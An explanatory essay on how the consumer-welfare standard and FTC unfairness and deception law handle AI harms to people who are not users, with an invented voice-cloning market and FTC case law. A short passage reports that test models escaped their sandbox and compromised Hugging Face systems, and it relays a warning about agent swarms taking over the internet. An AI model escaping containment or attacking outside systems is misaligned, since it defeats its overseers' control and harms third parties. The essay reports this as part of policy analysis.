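# AI risks to people who are not users, and the limits of the consumer-welfare standard

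## What does "consumer welfare" mean, and whom does it leave out?

Competition authorities and courts in many countries apply the consumer-welfare standard, under which a merger, a contract or a dominant firm's tactic is unlawful if it leaves buyers in the affected market worse off. *How China Accidentally Made Consumer Welfare Cool Again* (Takigawa and Radic, 2026) lists the usual signs of harm as higher prices, lower output, worse quality and slower innovation. *Wither Consumer Welfare?* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes the standard as the "lodestar" of American antitrust policy for more than four decades. A separate body of law, consumer protection, deals with sellers who deceive or mistreat the public. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both antitrust and consumer-protection law, and in 2026 it opened an investigation into the leading AI companies.

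Some of the worst harm that AI might do would fall on people who never bought or used the system responsible. For example, a criminal might use an AI model to break into the network of a hospital that is not a customer of the model's developer. It is far from obvious that a law designed to protect buyers can help the hospital, or that anyone should expect it to.

### Surplus and smoke

A household that heats with wood might be willing to pay up to $100 for a load that a dealer sells for $70. Its consumer surplus is $30, the difference between the most it would have paid and the price it paid. If the load costs the dealer $50 to cut and deliver, the dealer makes a $20 profit. Total surplus is the buyer's surplus plus the seller's profit, or $50 in this case.

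Someone with asthma lives next door. The smoke from that load costs the neighbour the equivalent of $60 in medicine and bad nights. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on someone who is not party to it. The neighbour corresponds to what AI policy might call a non-user, a person who is affected by an AI system but neither bought it nor uses it. The sale leaves the three people $10 worse off in total, although the buyer and seller both gained.

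Now suppose the town's two wood dealers merge and the price rises to $80. The household's surplus drops to $20 and the dealer's profit rises to $30. A court applying the consumer-welfare standard would object. A court looking at total surplus would find $50 both before and after, and would worry only about households that stopped buying wood at the new price. Neither court would consider the neighbour, who may breathe less smoke if people burn less wood. *Consumer Welfare Imperiled?* (2019) describes the goal of antitrust as the largest output, in quantity, quality or innovation, that is consistent with sustainable competition. That is an excellent goal for most goods, but a larger output of firewood also means more smoke.

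The simple model omits more than the neighbour. *The Consumer Welfare Standard* (2023), an OECD background note for competition officials, lists quality, service, change over time, employees, suppliers and anyone "external to the market" among the omissions. In practice, officials do weigh quality, range, service and innovation alongside price. But the OECD notes that they typically look only at consumers within the market in question, which leaves out even people who buy other products.

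### Which consumers?

Lawyers who agree that competition law should serve "consumer welfare" disagree about who the consumer is. Meese (2013), in *Reframing the (False?) Choice Between Purchaser Welfare and Total Welfare*, sorts them into two camps. One camp defines consumers as the purchasers in the relevant market and holds that courts should ban any practice that lowers their surplus, even if the firm gains more than they lose. The other camp follows Robert Bork, the American judge and scholar, and defines consumers as all the individuals in society. Everyone consumes something, including shareholders, so a monopolist's profit also counts toward consumer welfare under this definition.

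The choice of definition often makes no difference. A price-fixing cartel, for example, is bad under either one. But the definitions can lead to different decisions when a merger both raises prices and cuts costs. The OECD describes one such case, the merger of two Canadian propane distributors, Superior Propane and ICG. Canada's Competition Tribunal agreed with the government that prices would rise, but allowed the merger. It estimated cost savings of about 29.2 million Canadian dollars a year, against a deadweight loss (the value lost on sales that the higher price would prevent) of about 3 million. After an appeal, the Tribunal considered whether giving extra weight to poorer customers would change the result, and found that it would not. A test that counted only the buyers' surplus would very probably have blocked the merger.

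In principle, Bork's definition includes the asthmatic neighbour, who is an individual in society. But Meese shows that both camps calculate welfare effects with the same model, which the economist Oliver Williamson devised for mergers and which assumes that a transaction has no effect outside its own market. Meese objects that this leaves out the gains to buyers in other industries, which can use the labour and materials a firm saves. The same assumption also leaves out the harm that smoke does to the neighbour.

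A "total welfare" test could in theory include effects on the environment, inequality or democracy, according to the OECD, but in practice the few authorities that come close to using one generally count only effects on buyers and sellers. "Total surplus" is a more accurate name for what they measure, which leaves the term "total-welfare standard" for a test that counts gains and losses to everyone affected, including outsiders. The OECD calls something close to this the "citizen's welfare" standard and warns that adopting it would be a substantial departure for many authorities.

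A hypothetical merger in the same note shows how large a departure this is. Two firms that together employ up to 40% of a region's workers plan to merge, which would raise the price of one product they both make by 3 to 5%. Under the consumer-welfare standard, the authority would probably allow the merger if the firms sold one of the two businesses that make the product. Under the citizen's welfare standard, it would also have to weigh lower wages across the region, the merged firm's political influence there, and the gains to pensioners whose funds own the shares. It might block the whole deal. The wider test takes in more of the people who stand to lose, but it makes the decision much harder to predict.

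Few competition statutes name a standard, and courts and agencies have mostly worked one out case by case. New Zealand's act refers to the long-term benefit of consumers, while South Africa's lists employment, small firms and wider ownership among its purposes. The idea of competition law does not require the narrow reading of consumer welfare, so that reading is a choice people can defend or attack on its merits.

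The best-known rival standard would not do much for outsiders either. Critics of the consumer-welfare standard, many of them in the "neo-Brandeisian" movement (named after the early twentieth-century judge Louis Brandeis), want the law to protect competition as a process. Glick, Lozada and Bush (2026), in *The Consumer Welfare Standard and the Protect Competition Standard*, find that the two approaches overlap more than people usually acknowledge. The rival approach also covers workers and small suppliers, who benefit when firms compete. But competition would not help the neighbour who breathes the wood smoke, because ten competing wood dealers cause as much smoke as one, and probably more.

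The word "consumer" has a looser meaning in consumer-protection law. Officials ask whether a business deceived people or injured them unfairly, and unfairness has its own legal test. They do not have to define a market or estimate a surplus. A person can count as an injured consumer without having paid the company anything, as some of the FTC's examples show.

### The consumer frame in AI policy

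On January 3, 2025, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology and Division of Advertising Practices published a blog post, *AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm* (2025). It opened by separating the agency's work from the wider debate about AI safety. "Speculation about human extinction", the staff wrote, was "well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". The agency would look at AI through its "consumer protection and competition mission", which for the staff meant addressing harms such as commercial surveillance, fraud, impersonation and illegal discrimination.

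The cases the FTC staff chose as illustrations cover more people than that opening suggests. Some concern ordinary customers, such as buyers of AI tools that were supposed to make them money, but others do not. The agency had accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly marked shoppers as shoplifters, and those shoppers had not bought face recognition. It had also taken action against MyEx.com, a website that posted people's intimate images without their consent. Those people were not its customers, except in the sense that the site demanded fees to take the pictures down. The staff were already treating "consumer" as something like "member of the public whom a business harms". They set aside large, remote harms, and closed by asking companies to think about risks "in the here-and-now".

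A blog post is limited evidence of an agency's position. The law firm Mintz's *FTC Blog Outlines Factors for Companies to Consider About AI* (2025) described this one as less than formal guidance but probably a reflection of the agency's thinking. The post came out in the last weeks of Lina Khan's time as chair, and *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the agency later took it down along with two other AI posts from those years. Still, the post is unusually frank about the limits of what an agency with this mission covers.

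Within two years, these harms looked less remote. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI could be able to lead a swarm of software agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). At the end of that month the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, and in mid-October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas.

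An FTC spokesperson told CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the subpoenas concerned potential consumer protection violations. An unnamed source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Given that mix, the FTC may mean to treat an attack on an outsider as a violation in itself, or it may be investigating what the companies told their own customers about safety. A public interest law group has already argued the first, bolder position in court. Its suit over the Hugging Face breach accuses OpenAI of an unfair business practice that "threatens serious harm on the public", as quoted in Walker (2026), *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*.

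The FTC's competition mission can weigh against safety rules. Walker reports that the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has said AI firms are trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller rivals from catching up. An official who thinks first about market entry and rivalry may see a safety rule as a barrier. That worry is reasonable, because safety rules sometimes are barriers, but it doesn't determine whether a particular rule would protect anybody.

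*Artificial Intelligence and Antitrust Law* (Marar, 2024), a primer from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, gives a fuller defence of the consumer-welfare standard for AI. Marar calls antitrust law under the standard a "flexible, pragmatic tool" and argues that judges have been able to adapt it to one new technology after another because they assess most practices case by case, on economic evidence. In Marar's view, a mistaken ban deprives the public of an improvement it never sees. Marar also argues that if officials had to serve labour rights, the environment and fairness as well, they would be balancing aims that nobody can measure against one another, which invites arbitrary decisions and politics.

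Marar accepts that antitrust does not cover every danger from AI. The primer is consistent on this point: Marar mentions user safety, privacy, intellectual property and national security, and holds that some of these concerns overlap with consumer welfare while others belong in separate statutes. The flexibility Marar praises concerns which practices a court may examine and what evidence it may hear, but the standard is rather rigid about whose losses count.

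### Outside the transaction

A rigid consumer-welfare standard is hard to apply to three kinds of AI harm that reach people who are not users. The first is an attack on a third party who has no dealings with the developer. Someone uses an AI system to break into a network or defraud a stranger, or the system does so without instructions. The second is damage to shared information. Machine-made text, images and voices make news, records and evidence less trustworthy for everyone who relies on them, including people who never use AI. The third is a catastrophe, meaning a misuse or loss of control so large that it harms a whole population, most of whom had no part in buying or using the system.

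Defenders of the consumer-welfare standard can reasonably say that it does not fail these people, because nobody designed it for them. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine, Regulation (2025), relays the view of later scholars of the Chicago School, the economic tradition behind the standard, that antitrust is an "inherently limited body of law". They argue that most of the practices it deals with can do good as well as harm, and that judges will sometimes get them wrong. On this view, the standard is not to blame for harms outside antitrust's scope, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital.

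The defense that the consumer-welfare test was meant for another job works only if other laws protect people who are not users. If criminal law, liability for accidents and direct regulation of AI protect a non-user such as a hospital, the test's narrowness matters little. If they do not, officials who describe the dangers of AI as risks to consumers give the impression that non-users are protected when they are not. A court might also use the test to strike down a measure that would have protected non-users, which would be worse for the test's defenders because they could no longer just answer that it was meant for another job.

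## How can a product be good for its users and bad overall?

A whole market, like the sale of firewood, can harm outsiders more than it benefits its buyers and sellers. Whether it does depends partly on how the firms compete and what rules they work under.

In an invented market for AI voice cloning, a service that copies a person's voice from a recording, demand follows P = 100 − Q, where P is the yearly price of a subscription in dollars and Q is the number of subscriptions sold, in millions. The most eager customer would pay almost $100, and 40 million people would subscribe at $60. Each subscription costs $20 to supply. Most subscribers dub videos or restore a voice lost to illness, but a few impersonate people on the phone to steal money. This fraud does an average of $30 of harm per subscription, all of it to people who do not subscribe.

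### Counting the outsiders

If many firms compete, the price falls to the $20 cost and they sell 80 million subscriptions. The customers' surplus ranges from $80 for the customer who values the subscription most to zero for the one who values it least. The average is $40, for a total of $3,200 million. The firms just cover their costs. Outsiders lose $2,400 million, so the market's net benefit is $800 million.

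Now suppose one firm takes over. A monopolist earns the most by selling 40 million subscriptions at $60, because selling more would mean cutting the price for everyone. It makes a profit of $1,600 million, and its customers' surplus falls to $800 million, a quarter of what it was. But the harm to outsiders halves to $1,200 million, so the net benefit rises to $1,200 million.

A court applying the consumer-welfare standard would strongly prefer competition, which does leave customers much better off. A court looking at total surplus would also prefer competition, since it produces $3,200 million, compared with the $2,400 million that the monopolist and its customers share. Monopoly ranks higher only when the harm to outsiders is counted.

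The ranking of monopoly and competition reverses because the harm in this example is large. Moving from monopoly to competition adds $800 million of surplus and 40 million subscriptions, so competition is better as long as each subscription does less than $20 of harm. Most ordinary products probably do much less harm than the equivalent threshold, so a test that ignores outsiders will usually pick the right market structure for them. If each subscription does more than $40 of harm, the competitive market does more harm than good, and the product is bad overall. Its customers would still gain $3,200 million, and the harm would not appear in the price or the sales figures.

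### Taxing the harm

At $30 of harm per subscription, the last 30 million subscriptions are worth less to their buyers than they cost society. Each costs $50, of which the firm pays $20 and outsiders bear $30, but firms sell to anyone who values the service at more than $20. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou explained why a century ago in *The Economics of Welfare*. He observed that businesses look to their private return, and that self-interest puts resources to their best use only where the private return matches the return to society.

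A Pigouvian tax is set equal to the harm from each sale. A tax of $30 raises the price to $50 and cuts sales to 50 million. Customers keep a surplus of $1,250 million. The government collects $1,500 million, which equals the remaining harm, so the net benefit is also $1,250 million. No other level of sales would produce a larger net benefit, as long as the product itself stays the same. A cap on sales could achieve the same net benefit. But CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter with a similar example about banana plantations that pollute a fishery, notes that a government may struggle to set and enforce the right quota for each producer.

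A government also has to estimate the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a tax that is too low leaves part of the externality unpriced. A rough estimate can still do a lot of good. In the voice-cloning market, a tax of $15, half the correct amount, would deliver three-quarters of the possible gain, because it would prevent the sales that customers value least.

What the tax falls on matters more. Suppose that for $10 a subscription a firm could check that the owner of a voice has agreed to the copying, and that this would cut the harm from $30 to $5. A firm that owes $30 on every subscription whether or not it runs the check has no reason to run it, but if the tax were on the harm from fraud, the firm would spend $10 to save $25. Plott's *Externalities and Corrective Taxes* argues that, except under rather restrictive conditions, a corrective tax on a factory's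 product is a mistake, and that the tax should usually fall on the smoke. The right rate also changes once the safeguard is in place. Baumol and Oates (1971) describe a factory that does 50 cents of damage per unit of output before it fits smoke-control devices and 20 cents afterwards, and show that the correct tax is 20 cents. For the voice-cloning firms it would be $5 a subscription.

A government might require the check instead of imposing the tax. Each subscription then costs $30 to supply, and competing firms sell 70 million. The harm drops to $350 million and the net benefit rises to $2,100 million, the best result so far. But consumer surplus falls by $750 million, from $3,200 million to $2,450 million. Because the rule also raises the price and lowers output, it would fail a test based only on effects on customers, even though it is good overall.

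| Invented market (millions of dollars a year) | Subscriptions (millions) | Consumer surplus | Profit | Tax revenue | Harm to outsiders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Monopoly | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Competition with a $30 tax | 50 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Competition with the safeguard | 70 | 2,450 | 0 | 0 | 350 | 2,100 |

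### Could the victims bargain instead?

The economist Ronald Coase doubted that governments always need to step in when a business harms others. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) begins with a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Most economists had concluded from Pigou's work that the owner should be liable or pay a tax. Coase questioned this, arguing that if bargaining cost nothing, the people involved would reach the most valuable arrangement by themselves, whichever side the law favoured.

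The firewood sale is worth $50 to the household and the dealer together, and costs the neighbour $60. If the law allows the smoke, the neighbour can offer them $55 to call off the sale, and all three gain. If the law gives the neighbour a right to clean air, the other two would have to pay at least $60 for permission, which is more than the sale is worth to them. Nobody burns the wood in either case, but the law determines whether the neighbour has to pay to avoid the smoke.

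Coase knew that bargaining is rarely free, and bargaining over voice cloning would be extremely expensive. Before anyone knows whom the fraudsters will call, $2.4 billion of harm divided among the world's roughly eight billion people is an expected loss of 30 cents each. Hardly anyone would spend an afternoon negotiating over 30 cents. Those who did contribute would also protect everyone who had not, so most people would wait for others to pay. A legal right to refuse would not solve the problem, because the firms would need billions of signatures and any one person could hold out for more money. The economist Harold Demsetz made a similar point about smoke in 1967, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), writing that the number of parties may make negotiation too expensive to be worthwhile.

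The failure of bargaining does not prove that a government would succeed. Medema (2020) recounts that John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who took these effects seriously well before Pigou, hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it could do more harm than the effects themselves. Ruffin, in *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy*, warns that theory alone cannot determine the remedy, which depends on the institutions in each case. These are good reasons to be careful about which rule to adopt, but weaker reasons to leave the harm out of the calculation, since a government has to estimate the harm to know whether a remedy would be worse.

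### The monopolist as accidental environmentalist

In 1969 the economist James Buchanan described the result in the table's second row. A monopolist sells too little and a polluting industry sells too much, so when a monopolist pollutes, the two faults can partly cancel out. Buchanan warned that taxing such a monopolist can make things worse. A $30 tax on the voice-cloning monopolist would cut its sales from 40 million to 25 million and the net benefit from $1,200 million to about $940 million, because the monopolist was already selling less than the ideal 50 million.

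Economists have since measured the effect in the oil market. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and colleagues, 2024) compares the oil the world produced from 1970 to 2021 with what a perfectly competitive industry would have produced. OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries, held back supply, so people burned less oil. It also shifted some production to costlier fields outside the cartel, which tend to be dirtier, but the cut in volume mattered far more. A barrel from the United States emits about 0.63 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with 0.54 for one from Saudi Arabia, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Environmental Benefits of OPEC's Collusive Behavior* (2025). The researchers estimate that market power prevented about 67 billion tons of emissions and $4 trillion of climate damage, which is more than the economic waste it caused. Part of the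 benefit is delay, since someone may still burn the oil later.

Asker and colleagues say they are not advocating OPEC, and they did not estimate what it cost consumers. The invented market gives another reason to correct the harm and keep competition rather than accept a monopoly. The monopolist reduced fraud only by pricing out honest and dishonest users alike, and it had no more reason to pay for the check than competing firms would. Once the government requires the check, competition again produces the larger net benefit, $2,100 million against about $1,660 million under monopoly.

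Benefits to outsiders count in the same way. An AI tool that finds flaws in widely used software also protects people who have never heard of it, once the flaws are fixed. Suppose each subscription in the invented market did outsiders $10 of good and no harm. Competing firms would sell too few subscriptions, and a subsidy of $10 per subscription would raise the net benefit from $4,000 million to $4,050 million, while a monopoly would lower it to $2,800 million. A regulator who counts outsiders will therefore sometimes have to loosen a rule, or decline to make one, because the rule would deprive people who never buy a product of the protection it gives them.

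### More output, less welfare

Many antitrust lawyers use output as a shorthand for welfare, so they presume that a practice that increases sales is good for consumers. Newman (2022), in *The Output-Welfare Fallacy*, argues that output and welfare can easily move in opposite directions, and blames the shorthand for *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), a US Supreme Court decision he considers mistaken. American Express had forbidden shops to steer customers towards cheaper cards. The trial court found that this raised the price of nearly everything sold at retail nationwide. But the Supreme Court ruled for the company by five votes to four, because the majority wanted proof of reduced output and card transactions had been growing.

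Newman explains how a product's use can grow even as it harms people. Card companies attract customers with rewards such as cash back, and shops cover the cost by raising prices for everyone. Card use rises, and people who pay in cash because they have no card are worse off. Cardholders can lose too, because the card companies keep part of the money, but each cardholder is still better off with a card, given that everyone else has one. Newman cites research by Matthew Nagler that finds a similar pattern in large cars, which protect the people inside them but endanger everyone else, giving others a reason to buy large cars too.

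A measure that reduces such harm can therefore be worth having even if it lowers output. Newman's example is a 2019 agreement in which several carmakers promised California they would meet stricter emissions targets on all cars they sold in the United States. Cleaner cars might have cost more and sold less. The federal government opened an antitrust investigation into the agreement and later dropped it.

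Newman accepts consumer welfare as the goal and objects only to using output to measure it, so this criticism does not cover harm to outsiders. It is strongest when the consumers are also the victims. If the fraud in the invented market fell only on subscribers, they would gain $1,300 million from the required check, even though sales would drop by an eighth. No subscriber would buy the check individually, because almost all the benefit of one person's check goes to others. If the victims are not subscribers, a better measure of consumer welfare would still leave out their losses.

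### Safety in a race

A voice-cloning firm could run the check before any law required it, but it would then spend $30 to supply what its rivals supply for $20, and customers who lose nothing from the fraud would have little reason to pay the difference. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe the same problem for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They argue that companies have reason to make safe products because customers prefer them, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties, but that these pressures weaken when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A court system may buy software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, for example, but the software's mistakes mainly harm the defendants. Some harms, such as declining trust in online sources, are so diffuse that it is hard to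 hold any one company responsible, and future generations cannot penalise today's companies. They conclude that AI companies will probably invest too little in preventing such harm.

Competition can make this worse. Suppose each company would rather finish first than second, and second than third. A company that cuts its safety work to move faster improves its own chances and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to do the same. If they all do, they end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from being early, do not keep cutting safety to get ahead of each other. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

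The paper compares a race to cut safety with a price war. In both, the companies would be better off if they could all agree to hold back. But a price war mostly helps the public, and antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to end one. A race to cut safety is more like pollution, because the public is harmed when companies don't hold back. Someone who sees only rivalry and falling prices could easily mistake it for a price war.

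The argument has limits, most of which the authors acknowledge. It assumes that being first is valuable, but they cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better. To analyse a bad case, they treat companies as caring only about profit, though they do not believe this is true. The paper identifies an incentive but does not measure how much safety work any company has skipped. Ending the race would not be enough either, because a company with no rivals would still protect outsiders only as far as the law, its reputation or its conscience required.

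There was little regulation aimed at AI in 2019. There is more now, and economists have begun to model which rules work, but their models don't all count the welfare of the same people. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) study a company that supplies a large AI model to two competing firms, each of which adapts it with its own data and sells the result, as happens with AI legal assistants. They judge policies by consumer surplus and also track the firms' profits. In their model, policies that increase price competition do not always help consumers, because lower prices give the firms less reason to improve their products. These policies help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Policies that promote competition on quality always help consumers.

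Those findings are useful for understanding how AI companies and their customers share the gains, but when Qian and colleagues say that "all stakeholders benefit", they mean the model supplier, the two firms and the consumers. For legal assistants, that leaves out the person on the other side of a lawsuit who has to deal with an invented precedent. A similar model of the voice-cloning market would include the $3,200 million of consumer surplus but not the $2,400 million of fraud.

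*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The vendor makes the system just open enough to meet its customers' purchasing requirements. It then spends on prevention only as much as the risk of getting caught makes worthwhile, which can be well below the level that would be best for society. In an illustration with made-up numbers, harm has a 60% chance of occurring if the vendor does nothing. The vendor reduces this to 37% when customers find it hard to switch and nobody independent audits the system, and to 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits brings it down to zero.

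The model also allows for a penalty tied to the harm itself, similar to Plott's tax on the smoke. This gives the vendor a reason to prevent harm even when inspectors can see little of what the vendor does. In practice, someone would have to trace the harm to the vendor, and the victim may not know which company's system was involved.

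## How does consumer-protection law treat harm to people who are not customers?

A fraud victim who cannot tell which company's system cloned the voice on the phone might turn to a public agency, which can demand companies' records. In the United States, that agency would probably be the FTC. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the ban on unfair practices can more easily cover harm to people who are not customers. Since 1994, to find a practice unfair, the FTC has had to show that it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits "to consumers or to competition" do not outweigh it (Section 5(n), 15 U.S.C. 45(n)).

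### Who counts as a consumer?

Section 5(n) does not define "consumer", and the FTC has not limited the word to people who paid for something. The test comes from a policy statement that the FTC's five commissioners sent to two senators in 1980. One of their examples was a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given out free sample razor blades in a way that meant small children, who had not bought anything, could get hold of them.

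The clearest court decision is *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi ran Qchex, a website on which customers could create a cheque drawn on almost any bank account by typing in its details. Neovi did little to confirm that the account belonged to the customer, and fraudsters used the site to take money from strangers. Over about six years Neovi froze more than 13,000 customer accounts for fraud, but customers had already used those accounts to create nearly 155,000 cheques worth more than $400 million. Neovi blamed the fraudsters, but a federal appeals court held that Neovi had also caused the injury, because it created and delivered the cheques when it had reason to believe many were fraudulent. The court also held that people whose banks refunded them had still suffered an injury, since getting the money back took time and trouble.

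*FTC v. Accusearch* (2009) concerned a website that sold people's phone records to anyone who paid. Outside researchers obtained the records by fraud or other illegal means. The website's customers got what they wanted, but the people whose records it sold were injured, and some of them faced stalkers or had to change phone companies. Accusearch pointed out that the federal law on phone records applied to phone companies and not to it, but the appeals court held that a practice can be unfair without breaking any other law.

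The FTC has since sued Kochava, a company that sells location data from mobile phones, on a similar theory. Kochava's customers are other businesses, but the FTC is concerned about the phone owners, whom a buyer of the data could track to a clinic or a place of worship. A federal court let the case go ahead. Meal (2024), in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act*, criticises the court on several grounds, including its view that a loss of privacy can be a substantial injury by itself. But in his summary of the court's errors, he does not dispute that the phone owners are consumers.

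A hospital or a software company is harder to classify as a consumer than a person with a phone. In 2008, a federal court in Illinois accepted that small businesses and churches could be consumers under the FTC Act, but that case concerned equipment leases, so they were at least buying something. The FTC would have to interpret "consumer" more broadly to cover a large organisation that an AI system attacked, although it could also point to the patients or users who suffered as a result.

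### Choices an outsider never had

Harm to people who are not customers easily meets the requirement that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury. A stranger who gets a fraudulent call made with a voice-cloning service cannot avoid it by cancelling a subscription, as a dissatisfied customer could. A company might reply that victims should have protected themselves, for example by updating their software, though this argument would be stronger if the victim were a bank rather than a pensioner.

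The reason for the requirement applies less well to outsiders. The 1980 commissioners expected markets to correct themselves through consumer choice, and wrote that most unfairness cases aim to stop sellers from obstructing that choice. Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, likewise says the main purpose of the modern test is to protect "consumer sovereignty", people's ability to make informed choices for themselves. If a seller hides a defect, the FTC can make the seller reveal it and let buyers decide, but this does little for someone whom the buyers harm. Some legal scholars think the purpose of unfairness law is to protect people from others' unchecked power, which would suit outsiders better.

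Beales recounts that Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the FTC in the late 1970s, thought the agency could use its authority over unfair practices against polluters, tax cheats and employers of illegal immigrants. The FTC also tried to ban advertising to children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Congress was so annoyed by the agency's agenda that it withheld funding and shut the FTC down for several days. Pertschuk and his colleagues then signed the 1980 statement, which made injury to consumers the main criterion for unfairness.

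The commissioners still said that the FTC could sometimes act on the basis of "public policy", without proving injury separately, if a law or court decision had clearly condemned a practice. They noted that such cases could cover injuries beyond impaired consumer choice. But they would use this basis only where the policy was an appropriate one for the FTC to enforce. As an example, they cited a petition the FTC had denied in 1977, which sought a rule requiring fuller disclosure of the propellants in aerosol cans. Other scientific and legislative bodies were already studying the safety of fluorocarbons, a common propellant, and had more appropriate expertise or jurisdiction.

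Scientists warned in 1974 that fluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, which protects everyone from ultraviolet light, including people who never buy a spray can. The FTC left the problem to other federal agencies, which banned most uses of fluorocarbons as propellants in 1978, but it did not hold that such people were outside its protection. The ban was probably better than a label, because a buyer who switched to a pump spray would have received only a tiny share of the benefit. It is much less clear which American agency would do the same for a dangerous AI model.

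In 1994, Congress barred the FTC from using public policy as the main basis for calling a practice unfair, though the agency may still consider it as evidence. A case on behalf of people who are not customers therefore has to rest on their injury.

### Weighing victims against customers

The FTC must then compare the injury with the benefits of the practice, and the result depends largely on how it defines the practice. In the invented voice-cloning market with competing firms, subscribers gain more than outsiders lose, so a challenge to the sale of voice cloning itself would fail. But the FTC could challenge the failure to check that a voice's owner has consented. Skipping the check saves subscribers $750 million and costs outsiders $2,050 million, so the FTC should win.

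This assumes that the outsiders are consumers. If only subscribers counted, the FTC would lose either way, so the courts' broad reading of "consumers" in *Neovi* and *Accusearch* matters a great deal for AI.

The 1980 commissioners also promised to consider the burdens a remedy would place on society, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. An AI company could cite these burdens to oppose a safety requirement. Its argument would be reasonable if the requirement also slowed work that protects outsiders, such as finding flaws in widely used software.

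### One accident in 100,000

The commissioners wrote in 1980 that they were not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". A footnote adds that an injury can still be substantial if it does a small harm to many people or raises "a significant risk of concrete harm". Beales gives Orkin as an example of small harm to many people. The pest-control company broke 207,000 contracts that promised lifetime termite protection for a fixed annual fee. The average customer lost only about $7 a year, but the FTC found the practice unfair. By the same logic, voice-cloning fraud that costs the average person 30 cents could count as substantial injury, although it would be much harder to prove than a charge on a bill.

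The FTC's leading decision on rare, severe injuries is *International Harvester* (1984). The company's petrol tractors could spray hot fuel from the tank when a driver opened the cap, and the fuel sometimes caught fire. There were roughly 1.3 million of these tractors, and about a dozen people suffered serious burns, one of them fatal. The company knew of the problem for years but did not adequately warn owners.

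The commissioners found that the company's silence was unfair but not deceptive. As Beales explains, they thought an accident rate below 0.001% was too low to make the tractors unfit for ordinary use, so selling them without a warning did not mislead buyers about their fitness. The silence was unfair because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn about the danger. Even a small risk can therefore support a finding of unfairness if the precaution is cheap.

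This reasoning may not apply to an AI catastrophe, which would harm either everyone or no one. Each tractor was very unlikely to burn anyone, but across 1.3 million tractors it was almost certain that somebody would be burned. If a company's AI model had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, each person would face about a hundred times the risk that came with a tractor, yet there would be a 99.9% chance that nobody was hurt. A court that read "likely to cause" as "more likely than not" could therefore find the tractors unfair and the AI model lawful.

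Courts have not settled how likely an injury has to be. In a 2016 case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had left patients' data exposed, the FTC argued that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if its likelihood is low. An appeals court put the FTC's order on hold and doubted that "likely" could include an injury with a low likelihood. It later threw the order out on a different ground, that it was too vague to enforce. The *Kochava* court sided with the FTC, holding that a "significant risk" is enough, which Meal considers a misreading of the statute. Even on the FTC's reading, the agency would need evidence of how an AI system could cause the harm. International Harvester had decades of accidents to study, but no such record would exist before a catastrophe.

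### Deception needs someone to deceive

Deception is usually easier to prove than unfairness. According to ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the FTC does not have to show that any particular person was fooled. The FTC also does not have to weigh benefits. Beales calls deception a shortcut, because lies about important facts hardly ever have benefits that could justify them.

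A deception claim depends on a person who makes a decision about a product. If an AI company lets its model attack a stranger's computer but has told the stranger nothing, it has not deceived the stranger. It may have deceived its customers, if it advertised safeguards it did not have. An FTC order that made the company live up to its advertising could then protect the stranger too. But the company could also comply by advertising less, which would leave the stranger no safer.

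A customer of the AI company may also deceive an outsider. The FTC can sometimes sue a business that supplies the "means and instrumentalities" of someone else's deception. In 2024 it used this theory against Rytr, a company whose AI writing assistant could draft product reviews. A user chose a tone and some keywords, and the tool wrote a review that might describe experiences the user never had. Such reviews could mislead shoppers, most of whom had no dealings with Rytr.

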